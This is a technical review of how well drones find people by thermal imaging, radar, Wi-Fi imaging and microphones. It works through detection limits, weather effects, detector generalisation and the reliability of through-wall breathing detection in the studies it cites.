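Burke and colleagues also calculated the greatest height from which a drone could detect a person half a metre wide, seen from directly above, when the ground temperature varied by about 2 °C. They consider ten pixels necessary to tell a person from an animal of similar size. By that standard, the limit was 199 m for a person 10 °C warmer than the ground and 60 m for one 3 °C warmer. With five pixels, which might be enough where only people are likely to be warm, the limits rose to 397 m and 119 m. The 397 m figure looks too optimistic, because at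 that height one pixel of this camera covers about half a metre of ground, so the person would fill roughly one pixel. When the ground temperature varied by 3 °C instead of 2 °C, the person who was 3 °C warmer could not be detected at any height.

On a sunny day, bare ground may become hotter than a clothed person, then cool below that person's temperature in the evening. Each time the two temperatures match, the person fades from the image, an effect called thermal crossover. A more sensitive camera helps little, because the ground itself varies in temperature by more than the difference that remains. The person rarely disappears completely, since their face, jacket and boots have different temperatures and match the ground at different times. While the ground is warmer, the person appears as a dark shape, which software that looks for warm spots will miss even when the contrast is strong.

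### The poacher trial in Tanzania

Seven flights over open woodland in western Tanzania in March 2017 suggest how much the time of day affects detection. Students playing poachers stood or sat at chosen places, some in the open and some under trees. A drone with a 640 by 512 pixel thermal camera flew over them at 70 m and again at 100 m.

In *Addressing environmental and atmospheric challenges for capturing high-precision thermal infrared data*, Burke, Rashman and colleagues searched the recordings with simple software. The software kept the hottest 1% of pixels, discarded those with little local contrast, and then looked for patches 20 to 50 cm across.

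| Take-off | Site | People present | Found from 70 m | Found from 100 m | All detections (70 m / 100 m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 07:23 | 2 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 15 / 11 |
| 07:32 | 1 | 22 | 17 | 18 | 31 / 26 |
| 16:06 | 1 | 23 | 3 | 3 | 187 / 117 |
| 18:46 | 1 | 15 | 9 | 8 | 44 / 57 |
| 19:02 | 1 | 15 | 10 | 11 | 11 / 19 |
| 19:12 | 2 | 25 | 7 | 7 | 289 / 431 |
| 19:12 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 225 / 345 |

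From 70 m, the software found 28 of 33 people at dawn (85%), 29 of 62 in the evening (47%) and 3 of 23 in the afternoon (13%). Rocks and branches had stored the day's heat and were still warm after sunset, when searches for missing walkers often start. Seven flights are too few to isolate the effect of time of day, and the students' positions relative to the trees varied between flights. Burke and colleagues also chose the 1% rule after examining these same recordings, which may have inflated the results.

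The rule adapts to the temperature of the scene, but every scene has a hottest 1%, even one with nobody in it. In the afternoon, that 1% was mostly hot ground and branches. The totals in the last column can't be used to calculate precision, because the software often counted the same object again after the camera jerked. People who checked the detections could tell the rocks and branches from the students, so those false alarms were a failure of the software. But people couldn't see some of the students either, because leaves had blocked the radiation or the contrast had disappeared. Better software would have helped little in those cases.

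*Detecting ‘poachers’ with drones* (Hambrecht, Brown and colleagues, 2019) reports how well human analysts did in the same experiment. Three analysts with no experience in this task marked people in still images from the flights, shown in random order. They found a larger share of the students in thermal images than in colour ones. The comparison somewhat favoured the thermal camera, because the researchers had shrunk the colour images to the thermal camera's resolution and some of the flights were too dark for the colour camera.

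The statistical model that best fitted the thermal results contained three factors: canopy density, distance from the centre line of the image, and the analyst. According to its coefficients, if a student had a 50% chance of being found, raising canopy density by half of its full scale would reduce that chance to about 22%. Moving the student 20 m further from the centre line instead would reduce it from 50% to about 31%.

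Hambrecht and colleagues had no firm explanation for the effect of distance. The camera may account for part of it, since Burke and colleagues noticed that the edges of these images registered lower temperatures than the middle. A slanting line of sight also passes through more branches. Spacing the flight lines closer together so that they overlap would help in either case, but would require more flying.

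The best thermal model did not include altitude, and the software results hardly changed with altitude either. This applies only to the increase from 70 to 100 m, not to greater heights. The model also left out time of day, although this seemed to affect the software results strongly. But the model already allowed each flight its own detection rate, which could account for much of the difference between a cool morning and a warm evening.

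### How high can a drone search the sea?

Water has a more even temperature than land and contains few warm rocks or engines, so there is less to mistake for a swimmer in a thermal image. But in a warm sea, the swimmer may hardly stand out from the water. *Low Contrast Challenge and Limitations of Thermal Drones in Maritime Search* (2024) describes a night trial off the Croatian coast in late summer, when the sea was 20.7 °C. A drone photographed two volunteers, one in a swimsuit and one in a survival suit, from seven heights between 20 and 120 m.

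The swimmer's skin measured 22.5 °C, only 1.8 °C warmer than the sea. From a height of 20 m, the swimmer appeared as 33 bright pixels. At 110 m only three remained, all from the head, and above that height the swimmer was not visible. The survival suit insulated its wearer so well that its outer surface was about 2 °C colder than the sea, while the wearer's face measured 29 °C. This person appeared as a bright spot beside a dark outline and was still visible, as four pixels, at 120 m. That was the greatest height tested, so the maximum detection height may be greater.

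These heights are best cases. The researchers knew where the volunteers were, examined the images by eye on a computer and tested one person in each outfit. Four pixels can show that something warm is floating, but hardly that it is a person. The paper gives the limit for identification as 60 m in one place and 110 to 120 m in another. According to the paper, the detection distances in manufacturers' brochures assume a 50% success rate and don't account for the weather.

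Tilting the camera up reduces the number of pixels on a target even more than climbing does. In the same paper's calculations, a square metre of sea covers 41 pixels from 120 m when the camera points straight down, and 0.74 pixels when it tilts up by 70°. Pilots commonly begin a search by scanning the whole area from one spot. In a white paper on drone search techniques, the Norwegian Police advise them to climb to a good vantage point, turn the drone on the spot and pan the thermal camera over the area before starting a systematic pattern. This scan is quick and may find someone in the open at once. But a person at the far edge of the area may cover less than a pixel, so seeing nobody is very weak evidence that the far edge is empty.

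### Fog, smoke and rain

Smoke and thin haze consist mostly of particles much smaller than 10 micrometres, which scatter visible light strongly and long-wave infrared weakly. A thermal camera can therefore often see through smoke that blocks an ordinary camera's view, although flames and hot smoke emit radiation that can hide a person behind them. Many fog droplets are about as large as the infrared wavelength or larger, so a thermal camera may lose most of its advantage in thick fog. Burke and colleagues' report on Morecambe Bay is too general when it says that thermal cameras can see long distances through fog too dense for the eye.

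Absorption builds up with distance. If 80% of the radiation gets through 60 m of fog, 64% gets through 120 m, and a 3 °C difference between person and ground appears as 1.9 °C. Water vapour also absorbs some long-wave infrared, but over the 100 m or so below a drone, humid air usually blocks less of it than fog does. Falling rain and snow strongly absorb and scatter infrared. Rain also cools clothing and evens out ground temperatures, so contrast can stay low after the rain has stopped.

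On one evening flight in Tanzania, the thermal images looked hazy, although nobody on the ground had seen any mist. Burke and colleagues suspect that moisture condensed on the lens because the camera was cooler than the air.

Tests of detectors in bad weather mostly use software to add the weather to finished images. *WiSE-OD* (2025) did this with thermal images taken at street level. One version of its detector scored 80.2 out of 100 on the unaltered images, 78.1 with simulated fog and 10.4 with simulated snow. The simulation does not reproduce how droplets absorb heat radiation, so the small loss in fog is weak evidence of how the detector would perform in real fog. The same detector scored 53.9 on images with added motion blur. On moving drones, motion blur affects thermal cameras as well as ordinary ones.

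### Glass, metal and warm walls

Ordinary window glass lets visible light through but blocks long-wave infrared. A thermal camera pointed at a closed window records the temperature of the pane and a faint reflection of whatever is opposite. Someone standing behind the glass in a lit room may be easy to see with the naked eye but missing from the thermal image. Walls also block infrared, and the camera can detect only any warmth that slowly reaches their outer surface, so detecting people behind them requires other sensors.

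Smooth metal can mislead a thermal camera by reflecting heat from its surroundings. A polished sheet at 15 °C with an emissivity of 0.1 gets nine tenths of its signal from reflections. Facing a wall at 25 °C, it appears to be at about 24 °C. Under a clear night sky, which can look as cold as −30 °C, the same sheet appears to be at about −25 °C. A smooth car panel or metal door can also reflect a person, so the camera shows a warm figure where nobody is standing.

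Cities also contain many objects that really are warm. The false alarms at Morecambe Bay came from vehicle engines, roofs and rocks, even though the area has very few buildings. A city street also has chimneys, ventilation grilles, parked cars with warm bonnets, dogs, foxes, and walls that give off the day's heat well into the night. From high up, many of these look like warm patches about the size of a person's head and shoulders. They are hard to tell apart from people in a thermal image, because it has no colour and usually far fewer pixels than an ordinary image. A sensor of 640 by 512 pixels has about a twenty-fifth as many as a 4K video frame.

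Warm objects can hide people as well as be mistaken for them. In the thermal recordings from Cyprus, Riz and colleagues show one person who disappears against the heat of a vehicle behind them and another who fades into ground of almost the same temperature. Their annotators could still mark these people by following them through the video, and flagged them as hidden. Annotators can't do this with separate still images, so the labels for those images, like those for night photographs, leave out people whom nobody can see.

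### From 14 bits to 8

Thermal camera sensors often output 14-bit values (16,384 levels), while the screen and most detectors use 8 bits (256 levels). *A Survey on Infrared Image and Video Sets* (2022) explains that the raw values usually fill only a small part of their range and look almost blank. The camera stretches them to make a usable picture, and most methods of stretching permanently discard information.

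The loss depends on what else is in view. If a frame contains temperatures from 0 to 60 °C and the camera divides them evenly, each of the 256 levels covers about 0.23 °C. If a hot exhaust extends the range to 150 °C, each level covers about 0.59 °C, and a person half a degree warmer than the ground may appear the same grey as the ground. Many cameras readjust the range from frame to frame, so a person can become fainter just because a hot engine has come into view. Another common method assigns levels according to how many pixels have each temperature, so grass that fills most of the frame gets many levels and a small person gets few.

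This limit affected the Croatian sea trial. In an image of the swimmer taken from 80 m, most pixels were near the middle of the grey scale and hardly any were brighter than about 200 out of 255. The researchers expect a 10-bit image to show people in warm water more clearly, but they did not test one.

Giving a detector all the raw thermal data does not necessarily improve detection. *Thermal Chameleon* (2024) reports that, on a street-level dataset, detectors did worse with raw values than with ordinary 8-bit images, but did better when a network learned how to convert the raw values for the task. One likely reason is that the detectors' designs come from work on colour photographs, which have 8 bits per channel. HIT-UAV, the main drone benchmark for cities, cannot be used to compare raw and converted data because it contains only 8-bit images without temperatures. Any people erased by the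 conversion are already missing from the images used to test detectors.

### Recent detectors on thermal drone images

The trials in Tanzania and at Morecambe Bay used fixed rules about temperature and size. Neural networks have since replaced such rules, and they do much better on familiar kinds of images. Zhang and Su trained a small standard detector, YOLOv8-s, on 2,029 images from HIT-UAV and tested it on 579 others, taken by day and by night from 60 to 130 m. The median person measured 12 by 19 pixels. The detector reached a mean average precision (mAP) of about 0.93 at the usual overlap threshold of 0.5, and about 0.51 averaged over stricter thresholds.

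The higher figure is more relevant to a search team because the stricter rules mainly reject boxes that are a few pixels off. Even the usual rule is strict for such small targets. Zhang and Su looked at detections that matched a person but failed the usual rule, and 83.8% of them were correct by a distance measure that suits tiny boxes. Their centres were typically 4.5 pixels from the true position.

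The detector had some weaknesses despite its score of 0.93. In the third of the images with the lowest contrast, 78.6% of detections were false, though a sensible confidence threshold would remove many of them. The detector's confidence about the same person also varied with the background. Zhang and Su cut people out of low-contrast images and pasted them, otherwise unaltered, onto backgrounds from high-contrast images. Confidence rose by an average of 0.15, after correction for the effect of pasting. When they moved people from high-contrast images to low-contrast backgrounds, it fell by an average of 0.11. These averages come from only 44 and 36 cases, but a drop of that size could put a clearly visible person below the threshold.

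A larger concern is that such a detector may not work in another place, because its training and test images came from the same collection. When Riz and colleagues trained an older detector, Faster R-CNN, on HIT-UAV, it scored an average precision of 84.1 out of 100 for people and vehicles on that collection's test images. On their own rural images from Cyprus, it scored 39.5 at the runway and 21.3 on the farm track. One cause was that HIT-UAV includes many parked cars with cold engines, so the detector had learned to label dark patches as vehicles, and it found such patches all over the runway. A detector trained on both rural sites scored 18.5 on HIT-UAV's city images.

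On the test images in these transfers between city and countryside, the detector did worse on vehicles than on people. Riz and colleagues found the reverse when they trained nine detectors on runway images and tested them on a validation set from the farm track, filmed by day when the ground was warm. Averaged over strict overlap rules, none scored above 1.6 out of 100 for people, whereas most scored between 15 and 42 for vehicles. Two of the nine reached 11 and 12 for people after training with their designers' own methods of varying the images. The newest of these detectors dates from 2023, but Zhang and Su used detectors from the same family, so much of the high score on HIT-UAV comes from the match between training and test images. That score supports using thermal detectors over cities that resemble HIT-UAV, in similar weather, but it is weak evidence that they would work over an unfamiliar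 city on a hot night.

### What a second viewer finds

Even when the camera shows a warm figure clearly, the person watching the screen may overlook it. In *Imperfect detection and wildlife density estimation using aerial surveys*, Delisle, McGovern and colleagues (2023) measured this by having two trained viewers separately search the same recordings from a deer survey in Indiana. The recordings came from thermal and colour cameras on a crewed aircraft. The team flew by day, so that the colour camera could confirm what the thermal one showed, and only under cloud, which keeps the sun from warming the ground.

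The viewers often disagreed. Over snow from 300 m, they agreed on 71% of the possible deer in the thermal video, and on 86% when they counted only animals that the colour video clearly confirmed. Over snow from 450 m, agreement was between 55% and 62%. From the same height over bare ground, they agreed on 31% of possible deer and 43% of those they felt sure about. Each combination of height and ground came from a different region, so the landscape may explain some of the difference.

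The colour video also showed how reliable viewers' confidence was. From 300 m, 77% of the warm shapes that viewers had confidently called deer were deer, 6.5% were something else and the rest stayed unclear. Of the shapes they had marked as doubtful, 20% were deer and 61% were something else. A rescue team that ignored every doubtful shape would avoid many false alarms but would also miss some people.

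Comparing the animals marked by two independent viewers gives an estimate of how many each one misses. If the second viewer marks 100 deer and the first has marked 90 of the same animals, the first viewer's detection rate is about 90%. By this method, the first viewer found between 81% and 100% of the deer, depending on the conditions and on how strictly the viewers judged. Adding the second viewer raised the estimated deer density by 9% on average.

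The method assumes that every mark is a real deer, which was doubtful over bare ground. The first viewer's estimated detection rate for confident sightings there was 100%, although the two viewers agreed on only 43% of them. The first viewer had apparently marked everything the second had, and many more shapes. Either the second viewer missed more than half of the deer, or the first mistook other warm objects for deer. Without snow on the ground, the colour video did not show which.

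A second viewer cannot find an animal that the camera failed to show. Comparing two viewers also underestimates how many animals were missed if both tend to overlook the same faint shapes. To count those misses, someone has to know independently where the animals or people are, as the researchers in Tanzania did. Delisle and colleagues reviewed 62 wildlife studies that used thermal cameras from the air. Only 19 addressed animals hidden from the sensor, and only nine addressed animals that the viewer or software had overlooked.

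## Can a drone detect people behind walls or under rubble?

Cameras can sometimes detect a person partly hidden by branches or debris, but neither ordinary nor thermal cameras can see through a solid wall. Radar can see through some materials and pick up the small chest movements of someone breathing. However, a hovering drone moves more than the chest does, and much of the evidence for detecting people behind walls comes from stationary radars.

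### When part of the body shows

From 60 m, the lying adult in the earlier thermal example covers about 280 pixels. If a bush hides half the body, 140 remain, as many as the whole body would cover from 85 m. Losing the body's shape can matter more than losing pixels. A detector trained mostly on people in the open has learned from whole outlines, and a head and one shoulder may look more like a stone than a person to it. In the Tanzanian poacher trial, human analysts also found students less often under denser canopy.

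The usual overlap rule can make the loss look larger than it is. If annotators draw a box around the whole body and the detector marks only the 40% that is visible, the detection counts as a miss, even though it would have led a rescuer to the right spot.

A second viewing angle helps because it changes which part of the ground the cover hides. By similar triangles,

shift of the hidden patch = sideways movement × height of cover / (height of drone − height of cover)

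If a drone at 60 m moves 10 m sideways, the patch hidden by a branch 10 m above the ground shifts by 2 m, which is more than the length of a body. The patch hidden by a slab half a metre up shifts by only 8 cm. Changing the viewing angle therefore helps a lot under trees but very little under rubble, unless the slab has an open side and the drone can fly low enough to look in.

If the gaps in the leaves are independent and one view has a 40% chance of showing a given spot, two views have a 64% chance and five have 92%. Views from nearly the same place are blocked by the same branches, so they add much less. Software can also line up many images so that the ground matches, then average them, a technique called airborne optical sectioning. The ground stays sharp, while leaves at other heights blur into a faint haze. The method requires precise camera positions and a person who keeps still.

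### Why a thermal camera cannot see through a wall

Thermal cameras do not show people behind brick or concrete walls, because these materials absorb long-wave infrared in a thin layer at the surface. The camera records the temperature of the wall's outer face. *Non-Contact Vital Signs Detection with UAV-Borne Radars* (Rong, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2020), an overview of drone-carried sensors for breathing and heartbeat, lists "no penetration" as a drawback of both colour and thermal cameras.

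A person's warmth can reach the outer face of a wall only by conduction, which takes roughly the wall's thickness squared divided by the material's thermal diffusivity, about 0.5 mm² per second for brick. For a brick wall 100 mm thick, that is 20,000 seconds, or more than five hours. By then the warmth has also spread sideways by about the thickness of the wall, so even someone who leaned against the inside all night would leave only a faint blur. Beams and pipes inside walls show up in thermal images of houses only because they change the temperature of the surface in front of them. A thermal camera can still see through a hole in the debris or an open window, but not through closed glass.

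### How radar senses breathing

Radio waves with wavelengths of a few centimetres pass through dry brick, wood and plasterboard, but the material weakens them. The signal has to cross the wall twice, going in and coming back. If a wall lets through 10% of the power, at most 1% survives both crossings, and the body reflects only part of what reaches it. *Wi-Fi Sensing* (2019), a review of radio sensing, notes that walls weaken lower frequencies less than higher ones.

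A radar measures distance from the time an echo takes to return. Many rescue radars are ultra-wideband, which means that they send very short pulses spread over a wide range of frequencies, so that they can separate a wall's echo from that of a person a metre behind it. The timing alone is too coarse to show breathing. The radar therefore also measures the phase of the echo, which is the point in its cycle at which the wave arrives:

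phase change = 4π × displacement / wavelength

The factor is 4π rather than 2π because the wave travels out and back, so a 1 mm movement changes its path length by 2 mm. At 24 GHz the wavelength is 12.5 mm, so a 5 mm chest movement changes the phase by about 5 radians, most of a full cycle. The radar can easily measure this if nothing else moves.

But the formula also applies to movement of the radar. According to Rong and colleagues, a hovering drone drifts by a few centimetres even without wind. A drift of 5 cm changes the phase by about 50 radians, ten times as much as breathing does. A longer wavelength does not improve this ratio. At 7.29 GHz, a common frequency for small ultra-wideband radars, breathing changes the phase by about 1.5 radians and the drift changes it by about 15. Filtering by frequency may not separate the two either, because people breathe about once every three to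 five seconds and a drone can drift back and forth just as slowly.

Rong and colleagues point out that higher frequencies, which have shorter waves, are more sensitive to small movements but penetrate less. This makes a heartbeat particularly hard to measure through a wall, because it moves the chest by much less than a millimetre.

### Removing the drone's own movement

The most direct way to correct for the drone's movement is to compare the person's echo with that of a stationary object, such as a wall. The phase of the wall's echo changes only with the drone's movement, while the phase of the person's echo also changes with their breathing, so subtracting the first from the second leaves the breathing. Rong and colleagues suggest using the wall in front of the person as the reference.

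The reference object has to lie in nearly the same direction as the person. If the drone drifts 5 cm towards the person, its distance to an object 30° to one side shrinks by only 4.3 cm. That 7 mm difference is larger than the movement of the person's chest as they breathe.

*Advancing Remote Life Sensing for Search and Rescue* (Jing, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs no reference object. The radar records echoes in distance steps of about 5 cm, and a person's chest affects several neighbouring steps. Each step contains a different mixture of breathing, drone movement and background. The software takes five of these mixtures and separates them into signals that are as independent of one another as possible. The propellers' downwash complicated this by making the grass around the person sway at the same frequencies as breathing and heartbeat.

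A second radar can also record the drone's movement to compensate for it. *A Dual-Radar Noise Compensation System for UAV-Born Cardiopulmonary Vital Signs Detection*, published in 2025, describes a pair of 24 GHz radars tested with a robotic mover and one human subject. The error in the frequency of the measured movement was below 1%. The system's designers also flew it and believe they were the first to measure breathing in flight by this method, but the result concerns motion compensation, not detection through walls.

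Landing removes hover drift, and stopping the motors removes downwash. But the drone needs a stable place to land close to the person, which a collapsed building may not have. In *Real-time breath recognition by movies from a small drone*, Saitoh, Takahashi and colleagues (2021) went further and landed a small drone on the abdomens of 46 medical workers, who were told to breathe or to hold still. Other workers judged the breathing from video, so the method works only if the drone can reach a person in the open.

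Rong and colleagues propose powering the drone through a tether to the ground so that it can stay up for longer than a battery allows. A longer recording contains more breaths, which makes a regular rhythm easier to recognise. However, the drone can still drift, because a loose power cable does not hold it still to within millimetres.

### Wet concrete, metal and other movement

Water absorbs and reflects radio waves strongly, so wet concrete lets through much less of the signal than dry brick. Sheet metal reflects nearly all of it. Short waves pass through the gaps in steel reinforcement more easily than long waves, but the concrete around the steel weakens short waves more, so using a lower frequency, which means longer waves, does not always help. Rubble adds many surfaces at different angles, and an echo that bounces between them arrives late, which makes the person appear further away.

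Even a smooth wall distorts a radar's distance reading when the signal crosses it at an angle. Michalopoulos, Paliodimos and colleagues (2026), in *A Dataset for Victim Detection in Search-and-Rescue Operations*, measured this through a 27 cm wall of YTONG, a light aerated concrete. Directly opposite the target, the radar gave the correct distance of 157 cm. One metre to the side, it gave 210 cm instead of the true 186 cm, because the signal spent longer inside the wall, where it travels more slowly. The slanting path also weakened the signal.

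A radar with one antenna can separate people only by distance, so two people equally far away merge into one echo. With several antennas, it can also separate them by direction. In *Robust Phantom-Assisted Framework for Multi-Person Localization and Vital Signs Monitoring* (2025), a radar with several antennas measured three people at a time in a cluttered room. The 16 participants in the human trials breathed calmly and avoided large movements while the radar pointed at their chests, conditions that few people under rubble would meet. *Multi-person localization and breathing rate estimation* (2026) adds tests through a wall and through emulated rubble. Its estimated breathing rates followed the true ones, but with considerable scatter (a correlation of 0.79).

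Radar can miss a hidden person's breathing when someone else is walking nearby, and at a rescue site that is often a rescuer. In *Non-contact Vital Signs Detection in Dynamic Environments* (2025), the error in the measured breathing rate grew as a second person walked closer, even though the subject was only 60 cm from a 60 GHz radar. When the subject swayed slightly, one established processing method could no longer recover the breathing signal.

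Regular movement can produce a false alarm instead. A lamp on a 2.5 m cable swings about 19 times a minute, which is a normal breathing rate for an adult, and a dog's breathing can also be mistaken for a person's. *A Method for Remotely Sensing Vital Signs of Human Subjects Outdoors* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015) describes filters designed to reduce interference from moving objects, but filters that look for a steady rhythm can't reject other sources of rhythmic movement.

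### Radar tests from drones

Rong and colleagues flew two drones with ultra-wideband radars outdoors in Phoenix, Arizona. When a drone hovered close above a person's chest, the radar picked up both breathing and heartbeat. When it flew past in a straight line, the radar picked up only breathing. On another straight flight, echoes from along the path were combined into a rough map, which showed a person and a metal reflector as two bright spots. The breathing signal then showed which spot was the person.

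In two further demonstrations, the radar detected the breathing of a person under bedding, which hardly weakens radio waves, and detected a person walking behind a wall. The drone's drift matters far less when detecting a walker, who covers a metre in about a second, than when detecting breathing, which moves the chest by millimetres. The wall test therefore does not show that the drone could have detected someone lying unconscious behind the wall. Rong and colleagues give no error for either demonstration.

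*Experimental Study of Through-the-Wall Respiration Sign Detection Using Ultra-wideband Impulse Radar* (2020) tested a radar at various distances from a single-layer brick wall and proposed later use on drones. It favoured simple processing because a small drone has little computing power or energy to spare. Rohman, Andra and Nishimoto built on this work in *Through-the-Wall Human Respiration Detection Using UWB Impulse Radar on Hovering Drone* (2021), which addressed the harder problem of detecting breathing through a wall from a hovering drone.

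Jing and colleagues tested one person, who lay still and breathed normally for 30 seconds. On grass with nothing in the way, the radar measured 18.9 breaths a minute and a sensor on the body measured 18.7. Through a brick wall, the radar measured 19.9 and the sensor 18.8. The researchers attribute the larger error to the wall, but a 30-second recording resolves frequencies only to about two breaths a minute, so a difference of one breath may not be meaningful. The wall's effect is clearer in the signal-to-noise ratio, which fell from 12.5 to 9.0 decibels, meaning the signal was less than half as strong relative to the noise.

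Jing and colleagues call their system airborne, but they do not explicitly say that the drone was hovering during the wall test or give the wall's thickness. They claim their method outperforms an older one that used a metal plate as a fixed reference, but the only improvement was a cleaner signal. Both methods gave the same breathing rates in both tests.

The heartbeat result on grass is also less certain than its stated accuracy of 96.4% suggests. The person's heart beat at 1.25 Hz, almost exactly four times the breathing rate. Breathing produces weaker signals at multiples of its rate. The software filters out the third to fifth multiples, but any remnant of the fourth would be hard to tell from this heartbeat.

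A search team would mainly want to know whether anyone is there, and measuring a breathing rate accurately doesn't show that the system can detect whether someone is present. The software finds the distance at which the echo varies most and assumes that a person is at that distance. Every scene has such a distance, even an empty one, just as every thermal image from Tanzania had a hottest 1%. Without recordings of empty rooms, nobody can say how often the system would report a person when no one was there.

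The range is also short. In the tests on grass, the accuracy of the breathing rate fell from 98.5% at 2 m to 93.2% at 5 m, the limit of the radar's detection zone. Jing and colleagues suggest transmitting more power, but an echo's power falls with the fourth power of distance, so an echo from 60 m would be about 20,000 times weaker than one from 5 m. Jing and colleagues therefore intend the radar to hover over people whom camera drones have already found. A camera can't guide it to someone behind a wall. Rong and colleagues suggest looking for signals from victims' phones, but thick debris blocks those signals too. A researcher who located phones from an aircraft told Robohub that a phone's Wi-Fi signal would be undetectable under several metres of concrete.

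Radar passes through smoke much more easily than through a wall. *RF-Search* (2023) describes a drone-carried radar for finding unconscious people in smoke. The radar used echoes from stationary objects to correct for drift, and it identified victims with 92.5% accuracy. Identifying victims is closer to what a search team needs than measuring a breathing rate, but this result is not evidence that the radar works through brick or concrete.

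Another approach is to fly the drone into the damaged building, so the radar has less material to penetrate. Fraunhofer FHR's *UAV-Rescue* describes a German-Austrian project that had this as one aim. The institute calls the drone's own movement a key difficulty. It says its researchers were the first to extract vital signs with a drone-carried radar, but Rong and colleagues had reported doing so before the project began in 2021. In *Detection and Monitoring of People in Collapsed Buildings*, Stockel, Wallrath and colleagues (2024) present a rotating radar for such flights. Their software corrects for the drone's movement, tracks the echoes and estimates which of them come from people. They checked it against a separate vital-sign sensor.

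### Radars that stand still

Rescuers have used stationary radars for longer. In 2013, researchers tested FINDER, a radar based on technology from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, on people behind piles of rubble at a training site in Virginia. JPL's *New Technology Can Detect Heartbeats in Rubble* (2013) describes it as sensing both heartbeat and breathing. According to Fraunhofer's *Rapid rescue of buried people*, stationary radars of this type can search no farther than 20 to 30 m.

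The US Department of Homeland Security and a private developer have developed a newer device, DePLife. In a field assessment in October 2022, it detected people standing, lying or walking behind a wall and determined how many there were, according to the U.S. Fire Administration's *DHS Science and Technology Directorate Helps Responders See Through Walls with DePLife* (2023). According to Police1, a police news site, responders place it on a tripod, flush with the wall. The radar therefore doesn't drift as it would on a drone, and there is almost no distance between it and the wall.

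The department has since worked with a research laboratory to make the radar tolerate small movements. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Testing new technologies help law enforcement see through walls* lists the causes as the vibration of a hovering drone, light wind and the breathing of a responder holding the device. The partners announced successful field tests in June 2025, but Biometric Update's *DHS private sector pushes wireless biometric sensing capabilities forward* gives no error rate for them. Tolerating vibration is also a smaller achievement than correcting for several centimetres of drift.

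For the 2026 dataset by Michalopoulos and colleagues, six people took turns lying behind the YTONG wall, 1 or 2 m from it and in four orientations, while a ground robot moved along the other side, stopping at 11 positions to record for three minutes each. Two programs then judged from short sections of the recordings whether someone was there. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 78% and 83%. A separate method estimated the person's position with an average error of 0.49 m.

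These scores are hard to interpret because about 83% of the recordings contained a person. On the same mix, a program that always answered "person" would have an F1 score of about 91% for that answer. The false-alarm rate in empty rooms would be more informative. Dry aerated concrete is also easier to sense through than the reinforced floors of a collapsed building.

### Imaging a room with Wi-Fi and two drones

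In *3D Through-Wall Imaging with WiFi and Drones*, Karanam and Mostofi (2017) of the University of California, Santa Barbara, used two drones to map the inside of a closed structure without radar. One drone transmitted an ordinary Wi-Fi signal while the other measured its strength from elsewhere around the structure. Solid material between the drones changes the signal's strength. A single measurement shows only the combined effect of the material along the path, so the drones took many measurements from different positions.

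Software then divided the interior into small cells and estimated whether each was solid or empty. The team had fewer than 4 measurements for every 100 cells, so the software had to assume that neighbouring cells are usually alike and that the interior has a fairly simple layout. Those assumptions suit walls and large blocks better than a person half covered by debris.

The structure had four brick walls, and the drones had no earlier measurements of what was inside. UCSB's *X-Ray Eyes in the Sky* reports that the resulting image closely matched the real interior. The two published examples each cover an area of 2.96 by 2.96 m and a height of only 0.4 or 0.5 m. Unlike methods that look for motion, this one does not need the objects inside to move. But the images show solid shapes, not signs of life, so they would not distinguish an unconscious person from a heavy sack.

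The drones could also fly around the outside as needed, and each carried a tablet that tracked the drone's position. A collapsed building seldom offers such access, and its rubble is much less regular than a small brick structure. Other Wi-Fi systems track people through walls, but they use fixed equipment. *Wi-Fi Sensing* reviews one experiment that used 34 radio nodes to cover about 72 square metres.

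### Which results come from flights?

The table lists the experiments whose conditions are clearest.

| Experiment | Did a drone fly? | Barrier | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rong and colleagues | Yes | Bedding | One | Breathing detected, no error given |
| Rong and colleagues | Yes | Wall | One, walking | Movement detected, no error given |
| Jing and colleagues | Yes | None (open grass) | One | Breathing rate 1.3% too high |
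| Jing and colleagues | Not stated | Brick wall | One | Breathing rate 6.2% too high |
| Karanam and Mostofi | Yes, two | Brick walls | None | Image of objects |
| Michalopoulos and colleagues | No, ground robot that stopped to record | 27 cm aerated concrete | Six | F1 score of 78% and 83% |

Flight tests indicate that a drone can measure a person's breathing from a few metres away when nothing solid is in between. They also show that a drone can detect a walking person through a wall. The evidence that drones can detect a motionless person behind a wall is much weaker, and claims about counting people or finding them under rubble are based mainly on evidence from stationary devices.

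The table does not show what share of hidden people a flying drone would miss. A breathing signal that persists while the rescuers stand still is a good reason to dig or to bring a stationary radar. If the drone detects nothing, there may be no one there, or the person may be out of range, behind wet concrete or metal, or breathing too faintly for the radar to distinguish their chest movement from the drone's own drift.

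## Can a drone hear people over its own rotors?

A microphone can pick up people who are hidden from cameras. Most of the sound of a voice has wavelengths between about 10 cm and a metre, similar in size to many obstacles, so it bends around corners and tree trunks that block light. It also leaks through gaps in rubble. Izquierdo, del Val and colleagues (2020), in *Feasibility of Discriminating UAV Propellers Noise from Distress Signals*, considered listening from a drone inside burning buildings, where heat and smoke can make both thermal and ordinary cameras ineffective.

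A radar can in principle detect someone who is only breathing, but a microphone can detect only someone who makes a noise. Rotor noise may drown out even a loud call, because the rotors are much closer to the microphones than the person is.

### A shout against the rotors

Ego-noise is the sound that a drone's own motors, propellers and airflow make at its microphones. Part of it is a hum whose fundamental frequency rises with motor speed, with harmonics at multiples of that frequency. Turbulent air around the blades adds a hiss across a wide range of frequencies. In recordings of two small quadcopters for *DroneAudioset* (Gupta, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025), the noise was strong up to about 8 kHz. The harmonics of a voice lie mostly below 4 kHz, so filtering out the noisy frequencies would remove the voice too.

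Engineers give sound levels in decibels (dB). A difference of 10 dB is a factor of ten in power, and 20 dB is a factor of 100. In open air, the level falls with distance:

level at r metres = level at 1 m − 20 × log₁₀(r)

A shout of 90 dB at 1 m falls to about 60 dB at 30 m. Rotor noise often exceeds 80 dB at 1 m, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of about −20 dB, so the shout has a hundredth of the power of the noise. The SNR is usually even lower in practice, because microphones on a drone are usually less than a metre from the rotors. If the drone were a single point of sound, its noise would be 6 dB louder at 50 cm and 12 dB louder at 25 cm, and the SNR would fall to −26 or −32 dB. Normal speech, at about 60 dB at 1 m, would be 30 dB weaker than the shout. Rubble on top of the person would weaken either sound further.

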